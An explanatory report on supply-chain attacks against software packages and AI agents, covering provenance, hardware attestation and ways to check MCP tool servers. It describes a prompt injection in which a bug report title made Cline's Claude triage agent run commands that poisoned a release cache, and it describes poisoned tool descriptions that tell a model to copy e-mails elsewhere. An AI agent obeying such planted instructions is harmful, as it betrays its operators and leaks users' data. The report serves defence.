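On 19 May 2026 an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, Microsoft's Python library for building reliable multi-step processes, to PyPI. Importing any of them on Linux started a program that stole cloud credentials and passwords. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* traces the uploads to a stolen API token, a long-lived password that lets software publish packages. The package's page still linked to Microsoft's genuine repository, so visitors would have had little reason to be suspicious.

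Anyone could have detected the attack from public information, without checking a signature, by comparing the published versions with the repository. Developers normally mark the revision behind each release with a tag, but Microsoft's latest tag was for version 1.4.0, which came out in April. Versions 1.4.1, 1.4.2 and 1.4.3 had no tags. The last change to the code dated from 24 April, and the publishing workflow had not run on 19 May.

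A matching tag is weaker evidence that a release is genuine, because an attacker who can write to the repository can add one. Some honest projects also forget to tag their releases, so a missing tag is a reason to hold an upgrade and ask the maintainers. There may be little time to do this. According to the timeline in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Kurmi, 2026), the malicious versions appeared between 16:19 and 16:54 UTC, and Microsoft confirmed at 18:04 that it had withdrawn them.

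Provenance could not have helped durabletask's users, because no release of the package had any. Its absence from version 1.4.1 therefore looked normal. The project also did not use trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from one named workflow that identifies itself with a short-lived token. SafeDep points out that three workflows shared the project's single token, so a leak from any of them would have let an attacker publish any version from any machine.

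An attack on Cline, an open-source AI coding agent, shows that a missing statement can be informative. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's advisory, the release differed from version 2.2.3 only in one configuration file, where the attacker had added a command that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The damage was small because OpenClaw is not malicious, but the attacker could have installed malware the same way.

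StepSecurity, the security firm where Kurmi works, compared the registry's entries for different versions and found that Cline's automated workflow had published legitimate releases with provenance, while an ordinary user account had published 2.3.0 without it. Endor Labs, another security firm, noticed the same differences and the new install command. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to Rescana. The release remained available for about eight hours, and users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. An installer that refused Cline releases without provenance would have blocked it the whole time.

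Cline's advisory leaves some doubt about this history, because it says that publishing "now" uses provenance through GitHub Actions, which could mean that earlier releases did not. But the registry entry that StepSecurity quotes for an earlier release lists GitHub as the trusted publisher. Most likely, Cline had already set up trusted publishing but had left its old token active. An Endor Labs researcher quoted by The Hacker News drew the lesson that maintainers should disable publishing by token once they have a trusted publisher.

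The token probably leaked through another AI agent. Cline used Claude to sort incoming bug reports and had given it broad permissions. The researcher Adnan Khan had found that instructions in a report's title could make this agent run commands. An attacker could use those commands to plant malicious files in a cache that the nightly release job used. The Hacker News reports that the attacker did this.

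### A malicious release with valid provenance

The attack on TanStack also went through a cache, but the attacker did not need a stolen npm token. On 11 May 2026 the attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces TanStack's own account of how this was done.

One of TanStack's workflows measured how much each proposed change would add to the size of its software. It did this by running the proposed code, even when the code came from a stranger. The workflow also shared a cache of downloaded packages with the release workflow. At 11:11 UTC the attacker added malicious code to a proposal, and the workflow ran it. By 11:29 the workflow had saved a poisoned cache. Two minutes later the attacker removed the code and closed the proposal, which then appeared to change no files.

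Nearly eight hours later, maintainers merged two unrelated changes, and each merge started the release workflow. Both runs restored the poisoned cache. Tests failed in both runs, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but malware from the cache read the job's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to upload malicious packages directly to npm.

Every field in the provenance that Kurmi printed was accurate. GitHub had run release.yml from the main branch of TanStack/router on one of its own machines, and a legitimate merge had started the run. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, confirms that the attacker had not modified the workflow. A user who followed the link to the source code would have found nothing wrong with the code. But the provenance did not show what the cache contained, whether the tests had passed, or which program on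 the machine had made and uploaded the package.

Outsiders found the attack by examining the packages. Kurmi compared a clean release of one package with a malicious one:

| | Clean version | Malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 101 | 124 |
| Unpacked size | 867,818 bytes | 3,209,621 bytes |
| Unexplained script of 2.3 megabytes | Absent | Present |
| Dependency on code in the attacker's copy of the repository | Absent | Present |
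| Publisher | TanStack's trusted publisher | TanStack's trusted publisher |

The postmortem puts the discovery within 20 minutes of publication, and InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* repeats that figure. The postmortem's timeline suggests a little longer, since the two batches appeared at 19:20 and 19:26 and an outside researcher posted the first public report at about 19:50. That report listed 14 of the 42 packages. TanStack established the full number at around 21:00, after scanning all 295 of its packages.

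TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and acknowledges that it was lucky. The attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer if the malware had not broken the tests. SLSA argues that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

The malicious versions were published within six minutes, but most stayed available for hours because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, and npm's staff had to remove them. The advisory recommends auditing automated builds that installed TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:30, which is too narrow. Operators should check every installation from 19:20 until npm removed the version in question.

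Investigators also cannot rely on finding the added dependency, because it was written to run its code and then fail, and npm discards an optional dependency that fails to install. The large script is a better clue because it was identical in all the affected TanStack packages. The shop could search its stored container images for a file with the script's SHA-256 digest, which begins ab4fcada.

The malware also used stolen credentials to spread to other projects. Kurmi's list includes packages of the kind operators use to build agents, such as Mistral's client libraries for npm and PyPI, and guardrails-ai, a Python package for checking the output of language models.

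### The claim about Build Level 3

Kurmi wrote that the malicious packages had valid "SLSA Build Level 3" provenance. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) repeated the claim on the website of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. If they were right, even SLSA's highest build level would have failed to stop a fairly simple attack.

TanStack's postmortem does not claim any SLSA level. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, because the build runs on a hosted service that authenticates the provenance but does not have to isolate builds from one another. The attacker poisoned a cache that another build used, obtained the identity that signs provenance, and influenced a later build, all of which a level 3 service must prevent.

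SLSA has an interest in defending its scheme, but its correction is convincing. The written requirements for level 3 explicitly mention cache poisoning, and TanStack's account makes clear that it happened. The mistake was easy to make because a provenance statement has no field for the level, so the user has to infer it from the builder's identity and what is known about that builder.

npm's website was not a reliable guide either. Hartman reports that in a later wave of attacks, on 19 May, 42 malicious packages displayed forged Sigstore badges there. A user who checked the signed statement against the downloaded file would not have depended on the badge.

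GitHub, which owns npm, has since made this kind of attack harder. It says that since June 2026, less trusted workflows cannot alter the cache they share with others. Maintainers can also choose staged publishing, in which each new version waits until a person approves it with a second authentication factor. The malware on TanStack's build machine could not have given that approval.

### Did provenance fail?

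In the TanStack case, provenance failed for users who relied on it to block malicious packages. A careful user could have required a valid signature, the right repository and the right workflow, and still installed the malware. The valid provenance may even have given people confidence in the malicious release. Hartman advises against treating attestation badges as a sign that a package is safe to install.

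Provenance still helps investigators, because it narrows the possible causes and dates the event. The signed statements tied the malicious packages to two particular runs of one workflow. TanStack did not know this at first, so at about 20:10 it withdrew its team's permission to change the code in case an attacker had taken over someone's computer. By 21:30 it had identified the poisoned cache and the attacker's copy of the repository. With durabletask, by contrast, SafeDep could establish only that someone had used the token, not how they had obtained it. Provenance only partly explains this difference, since npm's own records also listed TanStack's trusted publisher.

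The time in the log marks the start of the exposure window, and an attacker cannot later change that time. If the shop had installed a TanStack package on 10 May and kept the file, the malicious releases of 11 May could not have affected that copy.

The objection and the reply both seem right, because they concern different uses. Koch makes the general point that a signed attestation may establish how a package was built but should not count as proof that the resulting system is safe.

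### Which attacks provenance exposes

Whether provenance exposes an attack depends mainly on whether the attacker worked outside the normal build or inside it.

| Attack | Does checking provenance expose it? |
|---|---|
| Uploading a release with a stolen registry token | Yes, if earlier releases had provenance and the user insists on it, as with Cline. No, if none did, as with durabletask |
| Publishing an impostor package from another repository | Yes, if the user checks the repository |
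| Replacing the file after the build | Yes, because its digest no longer matches the signed one |
| Running malware inside the release workflow | Usually not, as with TanStack. A level 3 service would have blocked the route through the cache |
| Adding malicious code to the source | No, because the statement correctly names the malicious revision |
| Compromising a package that the build uses | No, unless the user also checks that package |

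Attackers also reach the source code. Kurmi reports that on 5 June 2026 someone used a contributor's account to add malicious files to Azure/durabletask, another of Microsoft's repositories. He links the same account to the PyPI attack in May. The files configured Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other coding tools to start malware when a developer opened the project. If Microsoft had published a package from that revision, its repository, tag and provenance would all have matched.

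SLSA's newer Source Track is meant to help with such cases. It records how each revision entered the repository, including who was involved and whether the project's review rules were in force. A user could then reject a release whose source had skipped review, although a reviewer can still unknowingly approve malicious code.

A small operator whose agent depends on hundreds of packages would have a lot of checking to do. SLSA therefore also defines a verification summary, in which a trusted party checks a package's attestations and signs a single result. The operator could check only that signature, but would then depend on the other party's policy and diligence. For packages without attestations, the operator would still have to compare the published package with its source repository or have someone rebuild it from source.

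## Hardware evidence of what was running

The shop's manifest lists what the shop deployed on 16 November, and provenance can show how suppliers built the packages, but neither shows what ran on 20 November. An intruder with administrator access could have started a different scaffold without touching the manifest or the stored image. The agent's activity log would not be reliable evidence of what ran, because the scaffold writes it. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a record can be correctly signed even if someone has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter, since the signature shows only that the software held the right key.

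Some operators give each running process a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues note that such a certificate authenticates the container but not its content. Better evidence has to come from hardware that an intruder cannot reprogram. This hardware records digests of the software as it starts, then signs the digests.

### Measured boot

When a machine starts, several programs run in turn, and each one loads the next. In measured boot, each program computes the digest of the next one before starting it. It sends this digest, called a measurement, to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own signing keys and a set of registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them by the rule

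new value = H(old value, measurement)

where H is the hash function, applied to the two values joined together. A boot register starts at zero each time the machine restarts.

Real digests are too long to follow by hand, so the example below replaces H with a toy function that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits. The bootloader is the program that loads the kernel, the core of the operating system.

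| Step | Program measured | Measurement | Calculation | New register value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bootloader | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2 | Kernel | 85 | 7 × 412 + 85 = 2,969 | 969 |
| 3 | Scaffold | 230 | 7 × 969 + 230 = 7,013 | 13 |

The order of the measurements affects the register's final value because each step transforms the result of the earlier ones. If the first two measurements were swapped, the register would end at 279 instead of 13. An investigator could therefore tell if a security monitor had started after the scaffold instead of before it.

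Suppose an attacker has altered the bootloader, so that its measurement is 413 and the register ends at 62. Once the altered bootloader runs, it controls the machine and can report a false measurement for the kernel, but the program before it has already recorded 413. To hide the alteration, the attacker would need one more measurement that takes the register from 62 back to 13. This is easy with the toy function, where 579 works (7 × 62 + 579 = 1,013). For SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value.

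The register does not show which program changed, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the measurements. The investigator repeats the calculation over the log and compares the result with the register value that the chip signed. If the two values match, nobody has removed, altered or reordered an entry.

A TPM records whatever digests it receives and cannot check them against the programs. The evidence therefore depends on the first program in the chain, which nothing measures. Manufacturers can protect this program by putting it in read-only memory.

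### Roles and one exchange

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a general architecture for remote attestation. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *RFC 9334*, separate the following roles:

| Role | Task | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The rented machine that runs the agent |
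| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The shop's build server for the scaffold, and the makers of the firmware and operating system for the rest |
| Endorser | Vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip | The chip's manufacturer |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values | A separate server with a different administrator |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verifier's result | The payment service that carries out refunds |

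Suppose that on 20 November the agent's machine asks the payment service for access to refunds. The exchange could run as follows:

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine through the payment service.
2. The TPM signs its register values together with the nonce. The signed result is called a quote.
3. The machine sends the quote and the measurement log to the payment service, which forwards them to the verifier.
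4. The verifier checks the chip's certificate, the signature and the nonce, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier signs a result, such as "matches manifest record 14", and the payment service decides whether to allow refunds.

Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model. In their passport model, the machine itself gets the signed result from the verifier and can show it to several services.

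Without the nonce, an intruder could save a good quote, alter the machine and then send the saved quote. With the nonce, the verifier rejects the saved quote because it contains an old nonce. However, a correct nonce shows only that the chip signed the quote after the verifier chose the nonce. The measurements in the quote may date from the last restart, perhaps weeks earlier.

### Trusted execution environments and graphics processors

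Measured boot records what started, but it does not stop the cloud company's administrators from accessing the running agent's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that this lets one company run the chip, another secure it, and the customer control the data.

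Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the host's software never has. It also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. A remote verifier can check this signed measurement much as it would check a TPM quote.

The shop would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware physically. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that in a cloud, the company that houses the machine usually also runs the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines. The design protects the customer from that company's software but still relies on the company not to tamper with the hardware.

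Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and need their own evidence. NVIDIA's H100 measures its boot code, its firmware and whether it is in confidential computing mode, according to *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a verifier checks the GPU's attestation report together with Intel's quote for the virtual machine. The GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after attestation succeeds. The hardware then protects prompts, outputs and model weights in memory and on the links between chips.

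These GPU measurements describe the device's configuration. They do not show which model is loaded, so an operator that runs a downloaded model needs software inside the virtual machine to hash the model's files.

### Measuring the agent's parts

Birkholz and colleagues note that the kernel can measure an application the same way the bootloader measured the kernel. The shop could use this to start a small launcher program that would measure the container image and then start the scaffold. The scaffold could measure the text it receives later.

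| Part | What to hash | When | What the digest leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and packages | The container image | Before the launcher starts it | Changes to the running code in memory |
| System prompt | The exact text sent to the model | At the start of each session | Whether the model follows it |
| Tool list | All tool definitions received, in a fixed order | At the start of each session and whenever a server sends new ones | The code on remote tool servers |
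| Model files, if the operator has them | Every file, including the model's settings | Before loading them onto the GPU | Whether the approved model was sound |

The launcher has to measure the scaffold before the scaffold measures anything else. Otherwise a substituted scaffold could report the digest of the approved prompt and send the model a different prompt. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second takes 70 seconds, so an operator would do this when loading the model and not for every customer.

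The shop should use separate registers for parts that change at different times. If everything went into one register, each new prompt would change the value that shows whether the kernel is intact. Session data does not suit registers, because the final value would depend on the order in which customers arrived. Instead, the scaffold can pass the TPM a digest of the session's prompt and tool list, which the TPM will include in the signed quote as extra data.

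### Two studies of attestation for agents

Sokolov used this extra data to connect a quote to a record that states an agent's action, who authorised it and its outcome. Sokolov's software combined the digest of the outcome with a fresh nonce, and the TPM signed the combination along with its registers. One of the registers held a measurement for the model.

The verifier accepted the quote when the registers matched and the nonce was fresh. After Sokolov changed the model's measurement, the signature was still valid but the verifier reported a mismatch. It also rejected an old quote sent in reply to a new nonce, and a forged outcome presented with a genuine quote. In the mismatch case, an investigator who read only the action record would have seen a properly authorised action and no sign of a problem.

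The experiment ran on a single workstation with swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM, so no physical TPM produced the evidence. Sokolov used an invented digest instead of hashing a real model and wrote the action record for the test. The verifier was a minimal substitute that did not check manufacturers' endorsements. Sokolov acknowledges these limits and claims only to have shown that the method is feasible.

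The forgery test covered only an outcome substituted after signing. A TPM signs whatever extra data the running software gives it, so an attacker who took over the scaffold after startup could probably obtain a valid quote for a false outcome. An investigator could not reliably expose this by rerunning the model because, as Sokolov notes, random sampling and small differences in how parallel hardware adds numbers can change the output.

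In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a wider set of checks without real or simulated security hardware. Before an agent handles a request, their system compares the agent's model, one of its tools and the digest of its system prompt with approved values. It also checks certificates and permissions. Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations and attacked two of them in 14 ways, using five language models, five wordings of each attack and three repetitions.

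With all the checks on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. These totals include some values that Nguyen and Husain inferred without running the tests. Across the 11 attacks that they ran at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Much of the improvement came from the certificate and permission checks. The comparison of model, tool and prompt accounted for the rise from 61% to 76%, and it stopped every attempt to replace one of the three:

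| Attack | Stopped without the comparison | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altering the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The 100% figures follow almost directly from the design, because each attack changed a value that the comparison checks. The first column is more informative. The substituted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, worked normally, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the replacement. Without the comparison, the other two attacks were stopped only when the agent's model happened to refuse.

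The whole simulation ran in one process and did not measure program files, containers or the host machine. It identified the tool by its module and function names, so it presumably would not have detected an attacker who rewrote the code inside the function. It also checked only the first agent that a request reached, not agents involved later. The reported delay of 174 microseconds per request excludes hardware signing. Nguyen and Husain have also released an installable package that lets one organisation check a signed report of what another's agent is running. The agent's host produces the report, so a compromised host could falsify it.

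### Changes, remote tools and updates

Startup measurements miss later changes. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the running scaffold and alter its code in memory without changing the digest of the image on disk. Startup measurements also miss attacks such as EchoLeak, which alter no software. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, and recommend limiting how old the evidence may be.

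The shop can narrow the gap by measuring more often. Linux's IMA feature can hash programs and other files before the machine uses them and extend a TPM register with the results. Keylime, an open-source system, continually requests quotes and checks them against reference values. Together they could reveal a malicious program that someone started in the afternoon. They would still miss code that exists only in memory, although frequent restarts from a known image would limit how long it could survive.

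The shop's hardware cannot measure a remote tool's server, such as the e-mail company's. The e-mail company could attest its own server, but the shop would need reference values for it and would have to request fresh evidence for each session. Likewise, evidence about a hosted model has to come from the model's provider.

Updates make reference values outdated. In the toy example, a routine kernel update that changed the second measurement from 85 to 86 would move the final register value from 13 to 20. The verifier would report a mismatch, just as it would after an attack. If this happened every week, staff might start approving mismatches without investigating them.

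The shop can avoid most of these alarms if its build server adds the new measurements to the manifest before deploying an update. Under RFC 9334, a verifier can accept any value from a set, so the old and new versions can both pass during a gradual upgrade. Once the upgrade is complete, the shop should withdraw the old value, or an attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw and still pass.

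The shop depends on its suppliers to promptly publish values for firmware and operating systems. The IETF is drafting a common format for these values, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists among the working group's 2026 documents.

### Physical attacks since 2025

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could cheaply break its TEE using an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its socket. The Hacker News (2025) describes one such attack, Battering RAM, on servers with DDR4 memory. The interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

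In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this line of work to the DDR5 memory in newer servers. They built their interposer for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Their attack uses a weakness in how current server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value while the key stays the same (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

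Chuang and colleagues built a table of these repeated values and watched the memory while Intel's attestation software signed a single report. They matched what they saw against the table to recover the secret key that certifies the machine's attestation keys, and could then sign reports about software that had never run in a protected environment. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting evidence from another computer while their own workload ran without protection.

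The processor makers do not claim that their products protect against these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change this position, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. AMD plans no mitigation either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It said the same in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about a technique like the one Battering RAM uses. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for another attack that needs physical access. NVIDIA acknowledged the TEE.fail findings and was reportedly preparing a public statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

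This position is reasonable for a company that rents machines in a guarded data centre, because someone who poisons a software package from another country has no access to the memory sockets. It is much less reassuring when the verifier doesn't know where the machine producing the evidence is or who owns it. An attacker who extracts one key can forge reports on any computer, so the verifier should not accept every key that Intel or AMD has certified.

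Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only listed processors. RFC 9334 had already suggested that owners endorse only their own machines, because physical possession allows many attacks. *TEE Anchor* also proposes endorsement by an organisation. These measures would block forgeries signed with a key from an unlisted machine, but they would not help if a data centre employee attacked a listed one.

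### What to save at the time

An operator cannot recreate missing hardware evidence afterwards, because the boot registers return to zero at the next restart. The shop should store the following outside the machine as it collects each quote:

| What to save | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The signed quote and the measurement log | The quote shows whether the log is genuine, and the log identifies the program that changed |
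| The nonce and the time the verifier issued it | They establish the earliest time at which the chip could have signed |
| The chip's certificates and the manufacturer's security status for it that day | Certificates expire, and a manufacturer may later downgrade or revoke a chip |
| The reference values and the verifier's rules | Current values describe later versions of the software |
| The verifier's signed result | It shows what the shop knew at the time |
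| The manifest record and session numbers | They connect the state of the machine to a particular conversation |
| The files and text behind each digest | Nobody can recover them from the digest |

An investigator may be unable to tell when a quote was produced. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock, and a nonce helps date a quote only if the verifier recorded when it issued the nonce. Someone who extracted a signing key in January could also forge a quote that appeared to come from the previous November. If the verifier had entered a digest of each real quote in a transparency log when it arrived, the forgery would have no matching entry.

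The shop also has to decide how often to request a quote. A TPM quote includes a count of the machine's restarts. If the quotes from 9:00 and 10:00 have the same count and the same register values, the machine measured nothing new in between. If the count has changed, an intruder could have run altered software after the first quote, then restarted the machine with the original software before the second. The shop should therefore take a final quote before every planned restart. After an unplanned restart, the investigator cannot tell from the quotes what ran between the last quote and the restart.

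## Checking tools, tool servers and skills

Hardware attestation covers only the machines the shop rents. The shop's agent also depends on the e-mail company's tool server and a refund skill that an outsider wrote. The shop read both before approving them, but either could change afterwards.

### How an approved tool changes

A tool server sends its tool definitions each time an agent connects, so its owner can rewrite a description between sessions. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), software that uses MCP has no built-in way to detect such a change. The protocol also does not require a log of tool calls, so an investigator will find one only if the operator's scaffold wrote it.

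The owner can also change a tool's code without changing its description. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a hypothetical tool called Daily Wallpaper that a user approves for downloading pictures. Weeks later, the owner changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads any matching files. The version number stays at 1.0, so the user isn't asked to approve the tool again. Security researchers call changing a tool after approval in this way a rug pull.

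A tool's address can change too. The public MCP registry lists each remote server's name and address. If someone edits the address, the same name leads to a different machine. The publisher may have switched hosting companies, or an attacker may have taken over the publisher's account. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38* that MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so trust depends on the server's address or, for a local server, its file path.

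### What the shop can compare

| Component | What the shop can compare with its record | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Local order-lookup server | All installed files, the start command, the tool definitions and the responses | Changes in any online service that the server calls |
| Remote mail server | The address, the tool definitions and the responses | The server's code, and what it does with messages after receiving them |
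| Refund skill | Every text file and script | Web pages and programs that the text tells the agent to fetch |

The local server is the easiest to check because the shop holds its files. As with other packages, a valid signature would not rule out a compromised dependency. Such a dependency could see the inputs of every call in a session because, according to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), an agent usually starts a local server once and keeps that single process running throughout.

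A skill, unlike a tool server, has no fixed responses to compare. The model may carry out the skill's instructions differently each time, so the shop has to check the text and scripts directly.

### Pinning tool definitions

The shop pins a tool definition by recording the digest of the version it approved and withholding any other version until someone has reviewed it. When the shop approves the mail server, it saves the complete definitions, sorts the tools by name, converts the result to the standard JSON form described earlier, and computes one digest. At the start of each session, before the model sees any of the text, the scaffold computes the digest of the current definitions in the same way. If the digests differ, the scaffold withholds the tools and shows an employee the old and new wording side by side.

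The digest has to cover the whole tool definition. Shen and colleagues explain that the input format can contain its own descriptions, which the model also reads. An attacker could leave the tool's main description unchanged and hide an instruction in the description of the "subject" field.

As with settings files, stray spaces can cause false alarms. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared the stored results of a security scanner with the current registry and at first counted 781 outdated entries, but 34 of these differed only because the scanner had removed spaces at the ends of the text before hashing it.

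Pinning raises an alarm when the agent next fetches the definitions, which may be hours after the change. The check should run inside the scaffold, because a server could send clean definitions to a separate monitoring machine and poisoned ones to the agent. Some software already supports pinning. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites functions in Vercel's AI SDK, a developer toolkit, for fingerprinting tools and detecting drift.

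### Signed and versioned definitions

A changed digest does not show who made the change. Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), that would help with this. The provider gives each tool definition a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, then signs the whole definition. Any change requires a new version and signature. The user's software stores the version and digest that the user approved and checks later definitions against them.

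| What the server sends | Pinning by digest | ETDI |
|---|---|---|
| The approved definition, unchanged | No alarm | No alarm |
| A changed definition with an invalid signature | Alarm | Rejects the tool |
| A changed definition with a valid signature but the old version number | Alarm | Logs possible tampering and asks for approval again |
| A changed definition with a valid signature and a higher version number | Alarm | Asks for approval of the new version |
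| An older version | Alarm | Logs a warning, and the operator's policy decides |
| The approved definition, with different code behind it | No alarm | No alarm, unless the signed interface also changed |

Signatures help most in the second row. Suppose an intruder breaks into the e-mail company's tool server and adds an instruction for the model to copy every message to another address. If the company keeps its signing key on a different machine, the intruder cannot sign the new text, so the shop would know that the change had not gone through the company's normal process. With pinning alone, the change would look much like a routine edit. An intruder who also stole the key could sign the new text, and the shop would have to spot the added instruction when asked to approve it.

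The last row shows a weakness in the proposal. Bhatt and colleagues let providers include a digest of the tool's interface specification, which formally describes the requests that the tool's underlying service accepts. Changing that specification would force a new version. But the Daily Wallpaper provider could add the search for financial documents without changing the definition or the specification. ETDI would not detect this change, even though Bhatt and colleagues use this example to explain the problem. The permissions in the definition might still limit the damage if other software enforced them.

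ETDI also requires providers to manage signing keys and developers to add the checks to their agents. The shop, by contrast, can pin digests today without help from the e-mail company. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that ETDI's repeated approval requests could burden users.

### How often tool servers change

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the entire public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one published version. For these, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and remote address with the previous version's.

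| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to what the server advertised | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 36.4% |
| Added package | 11.1% |
| Removed package | 9.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

A change counted as silent if the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Most servers with silent changes had new descriptions, which is usually harmless. The 4.2% that moved to a different host (370 servers) are more worrying because the agent's data would go to another machine. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an agent's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

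The 51.1% figure excludes servers that had published only one version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers had changed. Kraishan reports that half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, and concludes that a typical user's review would already be out of date. That conclusion seems too strong, because many developers were probably correcting their first upload, and a user who installed the server a month later would have reviewed the corrected version.

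None of the 72,606 version records in the registry contains a tool definition. An investigator who wants the mail server's tool description from September therefore has to rely on the copies the shop keeps with its manifests.

Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of having a serious security weakness, such as accepting connections from anyone. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance explains both, and the association doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses. The scanner that found the weaknesses was unreliable. One person checked a sample of its findings by hand and judged 56% correct.

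Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days, from April to July 2026, and found that 75.2% of the servers never changed their entries. The quarter that did is close to the 21% in Kraishan's data. Over 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed their entry in some way and 3.3% changed the description. The 5% of servers with the most changes accounted for 61% of the total.

Bharti found that re-checking the 5% of servers that change most often would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. About half of all description changes came from servers that were new to the registry and had no history. Bharti recommends re-checking a description as soon as its digest changes, which happened about 39 times a day across the registry, and also re-checking the full list at regular intervals. A weekly pass over about 19,000 servers would mean about 2,700 checks a day.

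This advice is for services that scan the registry. Bharti measured only the registry's own descriptions, which have at most 100 characters, and did not observe the tool definitions that live servers send to models, so a server that rewrote its definitions every day could still be among the 75.2%. The shop still has a reason to be cautious with new servers, because in a group that Bharti followed from their arrival, changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

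### Repeating recorded tests

The shop can look for changes in a remote tool's code by sending it the same inputs at different times. Chen and colleagues developed ProbeID for this purpose, and others use similar tests to identify hosted models. It works as follows:

1. When the operator approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 test inputs from the tool's input format, including extreme values and each permitted option.
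2. It sends these inputs to the tool, removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and stores the responses.
3. Before the agent uses the tool later, ProbeID picks some of the test inputs at random and sends them again.
4. It gives each new response a score from 0, for no difference from the stored one, to 1, for a complete difference.
5. It averages the scores and refuses the tool if the average is too high.

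Suppose the order-lookup tool first returns a status of shipped, a price of 40 dollars and request number a81 for test order 1001. The score is 0 if only the request number later changes, for example to c07, but higher if the price changes to 45 dollars.

Removing variable details can also hide real changes. ProbeID ignores any field named "date", so a tool that started giving false delivery dates in such a field would pass.

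ProbeID can also pick out the genuine tool from several that have the same description. If the genuine tool is among the candidates, choosing the one with the lowest average score gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ when

m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of test inputs sent to each candidate | To be calculated |
| n + k | Number of candidates, made up of n registered tools and up to k impostors | 10 |
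| γ | How much higher every wrong tool's expected score is than the genuine tool's, at the least | 0.5 |
| δ | Acceptable probability of choosing a wrong tool | 0.05 |

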